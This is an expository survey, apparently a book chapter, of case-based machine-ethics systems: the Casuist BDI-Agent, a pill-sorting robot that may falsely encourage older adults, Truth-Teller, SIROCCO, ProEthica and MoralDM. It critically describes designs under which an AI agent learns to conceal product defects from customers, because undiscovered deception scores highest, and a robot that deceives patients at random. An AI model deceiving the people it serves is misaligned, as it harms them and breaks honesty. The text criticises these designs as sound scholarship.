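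That rule is much broader than what the program has recorded, which is one sale and one score. Whether the lesson is about concealment depends on how somebody has described the action. If the program had stored it as "offer a substitute", the same score would count against offering substitutes, even to a customer who knows what she is getting.

The scoring has more serious faults. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee state that the score lies between 0 and 1, but with one affected person the formula runs from −1 to 1, and with several people the score can fall outside even that range. Every action that causes more displeasure than pleasure gets a negative score, for which their scale has no label. An action that affects nobody scores exactly 0 and counts as fully unethical. The table applies their formula and labels to the sale and four invented variations.

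| What happens | Calculation | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concealed sale in the paper | 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.04 | Full unethical |
| The agent does something that affects nobody | 0 − 0 | 0 | Full unethical |
| An honest sale gives average pleasure for an average time | 0.6 × 0.6 − 0 | 0.36 | Unethical |
| The agent admits that the jumper isn't washable, and the customer leaves, slightly disappointed for a moment | 0 − 0.4 × 0.2 | −0.08 | None |
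| The agent conceals the fact, and the customer never finds out and is highly pleased for a very long time | 0.8 × 1 − 0 | 0.8 | Full ethical |

An ordinary honest sale does not score high enough to count as "ethical". A sale that causes no displeasure needs a combination such as high pleasure and high duration (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) to reach that label, so the agent would refuse to repeat most of the decent things it did. Shifting the bands to run from −1 to 1 would give every one-person score a label and put zero in the middle.

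It would not help with the last two rows. Telling the customer the truth scores lower than deceiving her in the original example, and a deception that she never discovers gets the highest label. The agent would store that last case as a precedent and repeat the concealment with similar customers. The evaluator has no input for whether anyone told the truth, so deception affects its result only through the displeasure of people who find out.

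### Where the moral content comes from

The formula is a version of hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee based it on earlier attempts to compute that theory. James Gips had multiplied each person's happiness by a weight for that person. Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen had multiplied the intensity of a pleasure by its duration and its probability. The new formula omits probability because the evaluator scores an action after its effects are known.

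A utilitarian would object that the Casuist BDI-Agent compares each action's score with a fixed threshold and never works out what the alternatives would have scored. Under utilitarianism, an action with a small positive balance is right if every alternative would have been worse.

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee intended to consider more than pleasure. Their list of factors also includes how responsible the agent was for the action and how voluntary the action was. They measure voluntariness with formulas by Wilhelmiina Hämäläinen that draw on Catholic ethics, where ignorance, passion, fear, violence and habit affect how freely a person acts. For example, someone who could not have known better is not acting voluntarily at all, while someone who could have found out has only a partial excuse. They also mention an argument by the philosopher Diane Jeske that people have duties to promote the perfection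 of others and the happiness of their friends, family and future selves. Their calculation for the shop uses none of this, and they leave the duties to future work.

So a general theory decides every case, although the design borrows the name of casuistry. The stored cases only record the evaluator's verdicts. If a designer kept the retriever, memory and loop but replaced the evaluator with one that scored sales by profit, the agent would fill its memory with precedents for concealment.

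The stored cases record how earlier customers reacted. The agent needs this information because its formula depends on how pleased or angry people will be, which a program with no model of customers cannot predict. But this is factual knowledge about customers. Each case has a number attached, rather than the reasons that a casuist takes from a paradigm and tests against the next situation. If the next customer wants the jumper as a stage prop that nobody will wash, the casuist can argue that the silence about washing hardly matters. The agent can take this into account only if its description of the situation includes what the jumper is for.

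In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) separate the source of a machine's moral guidance, such as rules, consequences or examples, from the method by which the machine reaches a decision. Their survey lists case-based reasoning among the bottom-up methods, which work from examples, and associates the evaluation of consequences with top-down design. On that scheme, the Casuist BDI-Agent has a bottom-up method and a top-down source, because it reasons from cases but also uses a moral theory to evaluate consequences.

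### Learning by doing wrong

When the memory holds no similar case, the agent chooses by its goals alone. The evaluator can't mark the action as wrong, because it relies on feedback that doesn't exist yet. Somebody therefore has to suffer each new kind of wrong that serves the agent's goals before the agent has any reason to avoid it. This may be tolerable with jumpers, but if the care robot learned the same way, Mrs Adler might have to discover the powder in her porridge before the robot had a stored case against putting it there. Cointe and colleagues' trader, despite its limits, applies its moral rules before it commits to a trade.

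An agent may also repeat an action after one bad experience with it. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee say that an agent which has found an action unethical won't use it again in a similar situation and will pick an alternative, but their printed algorithm doesn't ensure this. The fallback in step 4 receives the environment and the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, but not the retrieved case. Unless the designer also writes the bad verdict into the agent's beliefs, the agent has the same information and the same goal as before, so it will probably keep quiet about the washing again and store a second case with a bad score.

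A designer could repair the step by passing the rejected action along and removing it from the list. The agent would then move to the next most profitable option, which might be to call the jumper "washable with care". If three dishonest tactics all bring in more money than honesty, the agent has to harm three customers before it tells the truth. Even that assumes the agent retrieves all its failures at once, but the algorithm's retriever returns only one case. With two bad cases in memory, the agent could rule out one tactic and go back to the other.

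Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee want the agent to gather its cases in a simulation, so that it doesn't harm real customers while learning. This is only a partial answer, because a programmer has to decide how much a simulated customer minds being misled, and the agent's verdicts on deception will follow from that decision.

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee report no performance test. Their only evidence is the single sale, for which they made up the feedback, and they call the system preliminary and imperfect. Such limited evaluation was common in the field. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues surveyed 48 designs for ethical machines in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) and found that more than half had only an informal evaluation or none.

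Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009) also built a version that could reduce the first-encounter problem. *An artificial neural network approach for creating an ethical artificial agent* replaces the comparison of cases with a neural network, a program that learns from examples how to classify new ones. As part of the BDI agent's reasoning, the network uses several morally relevant factors to classify an action as permissible or impermissible. It can classify actions the agent has never tried, so an agent that consults it before acting doesn't have to test the action on its first customer. However, the agent can no longer cite an earlier case to justify its choice.

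Tolmeijer and colleagues report that the features in this version, such as the pleasure and displeasure of the agent and of others, still come from hedonistic act utilitarianism. They class it as a hybrid of consequentialism and particularism, the view that moral judgement has to proceed case by case without universal principles. Particularism suits a network better than the formula in the shop, because a network can learn to treat a feature differently depending on what accompanies it. The formula always counts pleasure in favour of an action, even the pleasure of a customer who has been fooled. Tolmeijer and colleagues also list the network among the designs that had been tested, with the moral opinions of non-experts as the standard.

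### Cases that come from surveys

A case-based machine can get its verdicts from people instead of a formula. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues describe a non-BDI design of this kind from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Penn State University. They conclude that a robot should be able to work with several moral theories, because people haven't agreed on a correct one.

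The test problem is whether a robot should lie when the lie might do some good. An older adult with memory problems practises sorting pills while a small humanoid robot, a NAO, watches and comments. Sorting pills correctly is very important, but the training is frustrating and people may give up. When the person makes a mistake, the robot can assess it accurately or offer false encouragement to keep the person going.

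Chen and colleagues collected the cases in early 2020 with two surveys about such situations. One drew 100 responses from ordinary adults on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and supplied the cases for what they call folk morality. For the other, they invited 30 experts in ethics and received 22 valid responses, which supplied the cases for utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics.

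Each case describes a situation by two features: whether the person's performance is acceptable or poor, and whether the person is calm or frustrated. It also contains probabilities for telling the truth and for deceiving, which Chen and colleagues derived from the survey answers. Before the session, someone chooses the moral framework. The robot then observes the person, finds the nearest case within that framework, and makes a weighted random choice between truth and deception. It picks a gesture using a second set of probabilities, which the researchers set themselves. In their example, the robot is using the utilitarian cases, and the person has just made a mistake but is performing acceptably and remains calm. The robot selects deception and does a happy dance move.

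The survey gives this robot verdicts before its first session, so it does not need to deceive anyone to learn what people think of deception. It also does not depend on one theory of what makes an action right. However, it can represent very little. Two features with two values each allow only four situations per framework, or 24 across all six. If the surveys cover all of them, the robot always finds an exact match and never has to reason by analogy. It cannot distinguish a person who is calm because she has stopped caring from one who is calm because the work is going well. Chen and colleagues say that a larger case base could include more features.

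The roulette wheel is a strange way to turn opinions into actions. If the answers gave deception a probability of 0.7, the robot would deceive the person about seven times in ten and tell the truth the other three, even though the situations were morally the same. A respondent who thought deception right in that situation presumably thought it right every time. Chen and colleagues vary the gestures so that the robot doesn't become repetitive, but they give no moral reason for leaving the choice between truth and deception to chance. Randomly false feedback could also defeat the purpose of the training for someone trying to learn which pills go where.

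It also matters whom the researchers ask. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that wide agreement doesn't make a moral opinion true, since people once widely agreed that slavery was acceptable. They also warn that experts in ethics are sometimes deeply divided. Anyone who builds a machine on popular opinion has to decide whose opinions count, how to measure them and how to combine them. This robot would deceive older adults with failing memories, but Chen and colleagues do not report surveying them as a group. They cite an earlier questionnaire in which most participants accepted a robot's deception if it benefited them, even though it lowered their trust, but they note that the study covered only low-risk groups.

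Chen and colleagues report no results from the robot in use. They were still implementing the design and planned to test it in pill sorting with an older adult and in a game with a child, to see whether people found its actions morally acceptable. They also expect the robot to add cases as it works, but they do not specify who or what would judge a situation that comes up during a session, when a survey can't.

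## How do programs find and compare relevant moral cases?

Chen and colleagues' pill-sorting robot can tell four situations apart, but most dilemmas are harder than these to match with a stored case. To learn from Mr Brandt's drowsiness when Mrs Adler complains of dizziness, the care robot needs a description of both cases, a way to find the first when the second comes up, and a way to tell which similarities and differences matter morally. Three systems built between 1995 and 2026 attempt parts of this work. All three prepare material for a person, who then chooses the action.

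### Comparing reasons for telling the truth

Truth-Teller, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a short comparison of them. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) draws on a casuistic procedure by the medical ethicist Carson Strong. In Strong's procedure, the reasoner lists the principles and duties that bear on a problem, then the available options, then the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. For each option, the reasoner finds a paradigm case that would justify it, and then decides which paradigm is closest to the present case. Truth-Teller performs only the kind of comparison needed for this last step.

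The program starts from a coded description of each case rather than a written story. The description lists the person who might tell the truth, the person who would hear it, anyone else affected, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. The program also has a hierarchy of about 80 relationships and a hierarchy of reasons. The hierarchy of reasons has four general reasons at the top, based on Sissela Bok's book *Lying*: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Every more specific reason falls under one of these.

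In the main example, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell his client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, a Little League baseball coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

| | Reasons to tell the truth | Reasons to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
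| Victor | The client's right to information as a consumer; the client's right to know about his inexperience; protecting the client from an unknown future harm; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Money; professional status |
| Terry | Setting the children an example of honesty; fairness to the other teams under the rules | A competitive advantage; sparing Sammie distress |

Truth-Teller then goes through four phases:

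1. **Alignment.** The program pairs up matching reasons. A client's right to know and a rival team's claim to a fair game are different things, but both descend from fairness, so the program links them. Terry's wish to set an example has no counterpart in Victor's case, and the program marks it as a difference.
2. **Qualification.** The program labels each reason by how critical its consequences are, how much trust and duty the relationship involves, and whether the reason is altruistic and rests on a principle. Lawyers owe their clients more than coaches owe opposing players, so fairness counts as stronger in Victor's case. On the other hand, all of Terry's reasons for honesty rest on principles, while Victor's include the hope of future business.
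3. **Marshalling.** The program assigns the pair to one of five types. Two cases may share reasons on both sides, share reasons on one side only, or share none. They may also be alike because both have critical consequences, or incomparable because only one does. The type determines which points the text will emphasise.
4. **Interpretation.** The program turns the selected points into English prose.

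The resulting text describes the two dilemmas as similar, then gives arguments for each man having the stronger basis for honesty. Victor's is that his client trusts him, while Terry's is that children are watching, his team's advantage is probably small, and his reasons are altruistic and principled. The text includes no conclusion about which argument wins or whether either man should speak up.

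Truth-Teller makes a quite different comparison when the second case is Josh's. Josh meets a murderer who has killed two of his three ex-wives and wants to know where the third one lives. The program begins with the difference in stakes, treats the dilemmas as hard to compare, and does not argue that one man has a better case for honesty than the other.

McLaren and Ashley define reason X as stronger than reason Y if X has more critical consequences, or if X does better on at least one of the other four labels (trust, duty, altruism, principle) and worse on none. When two reasons are equally critical and each does better on a different label, neither is stronger, which seems a sensible way to avoid false precision. But the definition is flawed because it can make two reasons each stronger than the other. Take a reason to warn a stranger that his brakes have failed and a reason to tell a client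 about a missed deadline. The warning is more critical, so it is stronger by the first half of the definition. If the client is owed more trust and duty and the two reasons are otherwise equal, the reason to tell the client is stronger by the second half. The program may well check criticality first, but the definition doesn't require it.

### The ethicists' grades

Five professional ethicists graded comparisons of cases from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The program Truth-Teller had written twenty of the comparisons, for randomly selected pairs of cases. A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written one each. The ethicists knew that some texts came from people and some from a program, but not which or how many. In a second experiment, they graded, as a set, five texts in which the program compared Victor's case with five others.

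| Mean grade | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller, twenty random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Two human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Truth-Teller, Victor's case against five others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The human average combines two texts with very different scores. One got 9, 8.8 and 8.8, so the other must have got about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. Two of the program's twenty texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures.

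Two texts are a very small sample of human work, as McLaren and Ashley acknowledge. Nor did the people and the program write about the same pairs of cases, so part of the gap may come from some pairs being easier to compare than others. McLaren and Ashley call the program "somewhat successful". Their main aims were to learn whether its comparisons were at least within the range of human ones and how they could improve the model. (The five people they thank for taking part include Strong, who may have been more sympathetic to the method than most.)

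They think the program's grade for sensitivity to context rose in the second experiment partly because the ethicists could see its task more clearly. Readers can tell that the program has changed its approach when they see Victor's case compared with one about a baseball team and then with one about a murderer, but not when they see only a single comparison.

Several ethicists complained that the program never considered hypotheticals. It treats every fact as fixed, so it can't consider whether Victor's silence would be worse if the client had asked him directly about his experience. The ethicists also tended to distrust matches based on general reasons. One objected to matching professional status with financial gain merely because both "produce benefit". The hierarchy has only four headings at the top, so many unlike reasons can match. McLaren and Ashley concede that people may usually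 look for exact matches when they compare dilemmas, and that they themselves still had to find out when an abstract match is of interest.

### Principles defined by their cases

Truth-Teller needs someone to supply both cases, whereas a professional ethics committee usually starts with one new case and an archive. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, has an unusually rich archive of more than 650 opinions from its Board of Ethical Review. The board, founded in 1954, consists of seven licensed engineers who assess how the society's code of ethics applies to particular circumstances. When NSPE upgraded the public database in 2019, *Trusty Guide Helps Students Find Their Way on the Ethical Path* (Ingraham and Siegel, 2019) described it as open to engineers, students and teachers, who could search it by topic, year or keyword.

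Keyword search can miss relevant opinions because it only finds those that use the same words. For example, someone worried about software that designs drainage systems may need an old opinion about an engineer who signed drawings outside his field, but the two texts may share few technical terms.

SIROCCO, the successor to Truth-Teller, searches for such opinions by their moral content. Given a new engineering dilemma, it retrieves decided cases and provisions of the code that the Board has applied before. Its name stands for "System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes", and operationalization is its main idea.

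*Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) explains that ethical principles are too abstract for a program to apply by formal deduction. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, attributes this to how people define principles. An intensional definition states the conditions that something must meet. For a rule that engineers should practise only within their competence, it would have to state what counts as competence for every bridge, boiler and computer program. An extensional definition lists instances. Experts often justify a decision by linking a principle to specific facts of the case, which operationalizes the principle. McLaren treats these links, collected over many decisions, as the definition of the principle.

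Suppose the Board had decided two cases about competence. In the first, a structural engineer signed electrical drawings that nobody qualified had checked, and the Board found she had broken the rule. In the second, she hired an electrical engineer to check them first, and the Board approved. Although neither opinion defines competence, together they link the rule to certain facts: the engineer's own field, her signature, and whether a specialist checked the work. If a new case concerns an engineer who signs computer-produced plans that nobody checked, a program with these links has reason to retrieve the rule and both opinions, even though neither opinion mentions computers.

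This way of defining a principle has limits. A provision that the Board has never applied has no extension, however important it may be. If the Board has applied a provision too leniently for decades, the program's definition of that provision will include the leniency.

The method requires someone to describe hundreds of facts in terms that a program can compare. McLaren and Ashley (1999), in *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, designed what they call a limited but expressive language for this, along with a web tool that helps people enter cases consistently. Consistency matters because one person might write that an engineer "approved" a drawing and another that she "signed" it, and a simple program would count these as different events. A restricted vocabulary prevents some of these false differences, but it also omits any real difference it has no word for. McLaren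 and Ashley also tested the first phase of SIROCCO's retrieval, including how sensitive it was to small variations in a case's description.

McLaren later tested whether the links between principles and facts help a program predict which principles and past cases are relevant to a new problem. In an ablation experiment, which removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes, he compared SIROCCO with a version that did not use the links. The full version did better, and it also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the opinions.

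The ablation is better evidence for McLaren's idea of operationalization than the comparison with full-text search, because the two versions of SIROCCO otherwise had the same design. The text-search comparison shows that SIROCCO as a whole is useful, but SIROCCO also had citations between cases and structured descriptions that people had prepared, so its lead can't all be credited to operationalization.

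SIROCCO leaves the decision to its user. In the invented example, it would be right to return both opinions even though they reached opposite conclusions, because an engineer about to sign unchecked plans can learn from each. She still has to decide which one her case resembles more and whether it binds her.

### Extracting the description with a language model

ProEthica, from Drexel University, works on the same Board's opinions but uses a large language model to describe the cases. In *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, Rauch (2025) presents it as an aid for professionals, not a replacement for their judgement. He reports that in early tests its output fitted professional standards better than the output of a language model alone, though he gives no figures.

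The model works within an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) uses one with nine kinds of component. A person's professional role generates principles, which specify concrete obligations. States describe the situation, and resources are the information that people in it can draw on. Events lead to actions, while capabilities and constraints limit what someone can or may do.

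They demonstrate it on the Board's Case 24-2, about the use of artificial intelligence in engineering practice. The model processes the text in three passes, each building on the previous one's results.

| Pass | Component | Number found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Roles | 4 | Engineer |
| | States | 16 | The engineer lacks competence in AI |
| | Resources | 29 | A provision of the NSPE code |
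| Norms | Principles | 18 | Hold public safety paramount |
| | Obligations | 18 | Verify designs generated by AI |
| | Constraints | 18 | Cannot certify beyond one's competence |
| | Capabilities | 20 | Can hire specialists |
| Time | Events | 3 | The client requests an AI design |
| | Actions | 7 | The engineer uses AI without verification |

Rauch and Weber report a total of 134 entities, but the numbers in their table add up to 133. The third pass also produced twelve temporal relations and six causal chains, including one that leads from the engineer's lack of competence to the breach of an obligation.

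A user checks the results after each pass. In this example, the user edited five definitions, approved three new classes for the ontology and adjusted one of the six causal chains. ProEthica then analysed the whole case and found two tensions between principles, including efficiency against competence, and two conflicts between obligations, including delivering on time against validating the design. It listed six actions people had taken and five alternatives they hadn't, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. The user could also correct this analysis before ProEthica stored it. The final display shows a timeline, the decision points, the relevant parts of the code and a comparison with 23 similar precedents.

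The six corrections to more than 130 entities in this example don't measure the model's error rate, because a user who reviews the list sees only what the model put there. If the model overlooked a warning that the engineer gave her client, the list has no entry for it, and only someone who goes back to the opinion will notice.

Case 24-2 is also easier to analyse than a new case would be, because its text includes the Board's questions, analysis and conclusions as well as the facts. "The engineer lacks competence in AI" is close to a finding, and a model can take it almost directly from the Board's discussion of her competence. In a new case, the engineer who describes the problem may mistakenly believe that she is competent.

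### What the citation test measures

*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) tests whether ProEthica finds the precedents that the Board had cited. The system turns the entities for each component into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Because it embeds the nine components separately, a user can ask for cases with similar principles but different actions, or trace a high score back to the entities that produced it. Comparing embeddings of whole passages gives only a single overall score, with no explanation.

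Across 119 cases, the structured methods recovered the cited precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection. They also did better than a method that embedded sections of the opinions' text.

How useful this is depends on the random rate, which depends on how many cases the system may return. The table below illustrates this and does not report ProEthica's results. It assumes that a search covers the other 118 cases and shows the average share of cited precedents that a list of a given length would contain.

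| Cases returned | Random selection | Three times random | Eight times random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 13% | 34% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 25% | 68% |

A system could score the same multiple of chance whether it finds almost none of the precedents or two thirds of them. Beating chance does show that the extracted descriptions contain information about which cases the Board considers related. The system's advantage over section embeddings is more informative, since any sensible search should beat chance.

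The Board's citations are a reasonable standard because experts chose them for a purpose, and nobody had to invent a score for moral similarity. But a board with hundreds of past opinions will overlook some relevant ones and may cite a familiar case out of habit. If ProEthica retrieved a better precedent that the Board had missed, the test would count it as an error, even though finding such cases is a large part of why a committee would want the system.

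The test may also be easier than real use. An opinion that relies on an earlier case often discusses the new facts in the earlier case's terms. If the model extracts its components from that discussion as well as from the facts, its descriptions of the two cases will be similar partly because the Board has already compared them. A committee with a new complaint has only the facts. A harder test would give the model the facts alone and check whether it can find the precedents the Board later cited.

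Success at retrieval also does not show that anyone decides better. In *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, Rauch (2026) reports a study in which evaluators with engineering training judged each of ProEthica's five views of a case helpful for analysing it. This is encouraging for a tool meant to support deliberation, but people can find a clear timeline helpful even when it leaves something out. Comparing decisions made with and without the tool would give better evidence of whether it improves them.

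### Hand coding and extraction errors

The three systems divide the work of describing cases differently. Truth-Teller needs a network of actors, relationships and reasons for every story. SIROCCO needs people to translate each opinion into its restricted language. This translation is slow, requires someone who understands both the profession and the notation, and must continue for as long as the Board issues opinions. Its advantage is that a person has read each case with its moral content in mind.

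ProEthica shifts much of this work to the model, but people still have to build the ontology and review the results. Rauch and Weber designed the framework so that other professions could use it, but in 2026 its extension to medicine and law was still only planned. Each field would need its own codes, cases and definitions. The 119 cases in the citation test are less than a fifth of NSPE's collection.

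The ontology prevents only some mistakes. It can make the model classify "the engineer lacks competence in AI" as a state rather than an action, and it can require the entry to fit a definition. But a false statement in the right format still passes, because the ontology can't establish whether the engineer actually lacked competence.

Human coders make mistakes too, but several coders will probably make different ones, and a second reader may disagree with the first. A single model could make the same mistake throughout an archive. Retrieval might still work well, because two cases with the same distortion still look alike, and a test based on citations could miss the problem. But anyone who reads the extracted obligations to reach a decision would get the distorted version.

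If a program has to describe Mrs Adler's refusal before it searches the care robot's case base, a single word in the description could change which cases it finds. "Patient declines treatment" would bring up the case of Mr Brandt and the nurse who moved his dose. "Patient is non-compliant" might bring up cases about getting reluctant patients to swallow their tablets, and the solution in one of those could be to mix the tablets into porridge. Both descriptions fit what happened at eight o'clock, and the search can work correctly with either.

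## How does a machine carry a verdict from one case to another?

Suppose the care robot has found the right case, that of Mr Brandt, whose nurse moved his painkiller to bedtime because it made him drowsy. The robot still has to work out which parts of his case correspond to which parts of Mrs Adler's, and what that means for her tablet. SIROCCO and ProEthica leave this step to a person. MoralDM, a program from Northwestern University, does it using a theory of analogy from psychology.

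### Structure mapping

A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something. It doesn't matter to the comparison that both are often cylindrical or that they differ in size. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, concluded from examples like this that an analogy carries over the relations between things but few of their attributes. An attribute is a statement about one thing, such as LARGE(x). A relation connects two or more things, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation connects statements. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that x hits y and y therefore strikes z.

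The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program first published in 1986, turns the theory into an algorithm. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, describe its current version. Say that the robot's two descriptions contain these statements:

| Mr Brandt (known case) | Mrs Adler (new case) |
|---|---|
| CAUSES(painkiller, drowsiness) | CAUSES(tablet, dizziness) |
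| REFUSES(Brandt, painkiller) | REFUSES(Adler, tablet) |
| REASON[CAUSES(painkiller, drowsiness), REFUSES(Brandt, painkiller)] | REASON[CAUSES(tablet, dizziness), REFUSES(Adler, tablet)] |
| SOLVES[MOVES(nurse, painkiller), REFUSES(Brandt, painkiller)] | |
| | REFUSES(Adler, porridge) |

1. **Match relations.** SME pairs each relation in one description with every relation of the same name in the other, along with the things they connect. Both of Mrs Adler's refusals match Mr Brandt's, so the painkiller pairs with the tablet and also with the porridge.
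2. **Require consistency.** Each item may have only one partner, and two statements may correspond only if the things they mention also correspond. The painkiller can't be both the tablet and the porridge, so SME marks those pairings as incompatible. It groups the compatible ones into connected clusters.
3. **Prefer connected systems.** A match between higher-order relations raises the score of the matches beneath it. The tablet gets this support because Mrs Adler's reason for refusing it matches Mr Brandt's reason, while her refusal of the porridge has no stated reason. SME starts with the highest-scoring cluster and adds any others that are consistent with it.
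4. **Project what is missing.** Mr Brandt's refusal has a solution attached and Mrs Adler's has none. SME fills the gap with a *candidate inference*: the nurse moves the tablet, and this solves the refusal. (Her description mentions no nurse, so SME inserts a placeholder for someone like the nurse.)

Gentner calls the preference in step 3 *systematicity*. It explains why people who compare an atom to the solar system carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets but not the fact that it is hotter. Mass, unlike heat, belongs to the same system of causes as attraction and orbit.

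These rules depend only on the form of the descriptions, not their content, so an inference that satisfies them can still be false. The encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) adds that an inference must not contradict what is already known about the new case and, where someone has a goal, should be relevant to it. The robot would have to check that Mrs Adler's drug allows a later dose.

Matching moral cases can go wrong before that check. Mrs Adler's lucidity is an attribute, LUCID(Adler), and the 1983 rules discard attributes. The current SME matches them too, but relations usually outweigh them. Her lucidity is certain to enter the mapping only if the encoder connects it to something, for instance by writing that it is a reason to respect her refusal. Covert medication, by contrast, involves a long causal chain: crushing the tablet lets it dissolve, dissolving it gets her to swallow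 it, and swallowing it lowers her blood pressure. Systematicity favours this chain over an isolated statement that she refused.

### MoralDM

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a system built to reproduce the judgements people make in psychological experiments. In the paper's main example, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to divert it. Psychologists explain such answers by *protected values*, also called sacred values, which people refuse to trade off whatever the consequences. Someone who holds life as a protected value may refuse to cause 100 deaths even to prevent 1,000.

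MoralDM handles a dilemma in six steps:

1. **Translate.** Someone rewrites the dilemma in simplified English, and a language system turns it into logical statements with some human help. The simplified text states causal links outright, as in "The order will cause 100 people to die in the first refugee camp."
2. **Detect protected values.** The program applies a fixed set of rules to a stored list of such values. Causing someone's death is on the list.
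3. **Compare the outcomes roughly.** It adds up lives saved and lost, which gives 900 for diverting the convoy and −900 for doing nothing. It then labels the two totals as close or distant. A protected value makes "close" more likely.
4. **Apply rules.** Without a protected value, the program picks the option with the higher total. If there is a protected value and the totals are close, it picks the option that doesn't violate the value. If they are distant, it goes back to the higher total.
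5. **Consult solved dilemmas.** SME compares the new dilemma with every solved one. A solved dilemma gets a vote if it is similar enough and its totals have the same label.
6. **Combine.** If the rules and the analogies disagree, the rules win. If only one of them produces an answer, the program gives that answer.

For the convoy, the rules lead to inaction. Analogy gives the same answer from a road-safety dilemma in which a scheme saves 50 lives a year in one area, and moving its funds elsewhere would save 200 but lose the 50. The program had already decided against moving the funds. That story also involves a choice between acting and not acting, with the same kinds of consequences, so SME can map "don't move the funds" onto "don't divert the convoy" even though the story has no trucks or refugees.

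The rough comparison in step 3 depends on a number k, which sets how far apart two totals can be and still count as close:

A is close to B if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)

Dehghani and colleagues say that k starts at 0 for the convoy and that the protected value raises it to 1, which makes 900 and −900 close. But under their printed formula the totals would count as distant, because they are 1,800 apart, which is more than 1 × 900, and the program would divert the convoy. Presumably the program's calculation differed slightly from the printed formula.

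The method also fails to account for how many lives are at stake. The starting value of k is 1 minus the ratio of the two totals, ignoring their signs. When each option saves one group and loses the other, the totals are always equal and opposite, so k always starts at 0. If the program behaves as reported, it would refuse to sacrifice one person for a million just as it refuses to sacrifice 100 for 1,000. The psychological research found only that people become *less* sensitive to numbers when a protected value is involved.

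### MoralDM's tests

In all three tests, an answer counted as correct if most participants in the original studies had chosen it. The first test used eight dilemmas from two studies, and MoralDM got all eight right. Analogy failed on three of them, once because the memory was still empty and twice because no stored dilemma had a similar causal structure. In those three cases, the rules supplied the answer.

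The chance of getting eight out of eight by guessing is 1 in 256. But a program that always chose the option with the lower total would also have scored eight, because Dehghani and colleagues had picked dilemmas in which people preferred that option.

The second test used 12 dilemmas, 8 of which the researchers encoded by hand because the language system couldn't translate them. The rules alone got 8 right, analogy alone got 11, and the two together also got 11. The rules failed on a dilemma about Israeli settlements because the program had no information that Israelis might treat this land as a protected value. Analogy solved it by matching it with other dilemmas, such as one about a nature preserve that people refused to trade away.

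For the third test, Dehghani and colleagues took the eight solved dilemmas from the first test and built all 254 possible case libraries that left out at least one. They then had the program try to solve the dilemmas missing from each library by analogy alone. With more stored cases, the program found more right answers and left fewer dilemmas unanswered. The share of wrong answers went from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant.

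### Single cases against generalisations

MoralDM compares a new dilemma with every case in its memory, which would take too long with thousands of cases. People, by contrast, are mostly reminded of cases that look similar on the surface. In a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino that Gentner describes, participants had to argue for something by analogy in scenarios that matched the plots of popular films they had seen. 70% used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it didn't.

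Relying on a past case because its surface details match a new one is risky in ethics. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015) illustrates this with two stories about a bomb that is about to kill nine people in a restaurant. In one, you can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In the other, you can throw one guest onto the bomb. Participants generally accepted the first action and rejected the second. The principle of double effect, which one of Cointe and colleagues' agents also used, explains the difference: the guest's death is a side effect in the first story and a means in the second. But the stories share so many details that someone who knows one will probably think of it on hearing the other, and may wrongly apply the same verdict.

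Blass and Forbus tested whether merging similar cases into a generalisation helps a program avoid this mistake. Their program replaces the individuals that differ between the cases with abstract ones and records how often each fact occurred. A fact true in one of three cases gets a probability of 1/3, and the program ignores facts whose probability is below a cut-off. Details such as bombs and trolleys tend to fall below it, while the relations the cases share remain.

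Blass and Forbus tested the program on eight dilemmas, in four easily confused pairs like the two bomb stories. Each dilemma therefore had three others with the same moral structure and four with the opposite one. They ran each dilemma with every possible subset of the other seven in memory. To find a match, the program first made a quick, crude comparison of contents, kept up to three candidates, and ran SME on those. If none worked, it searched once more, excluding those candidates.

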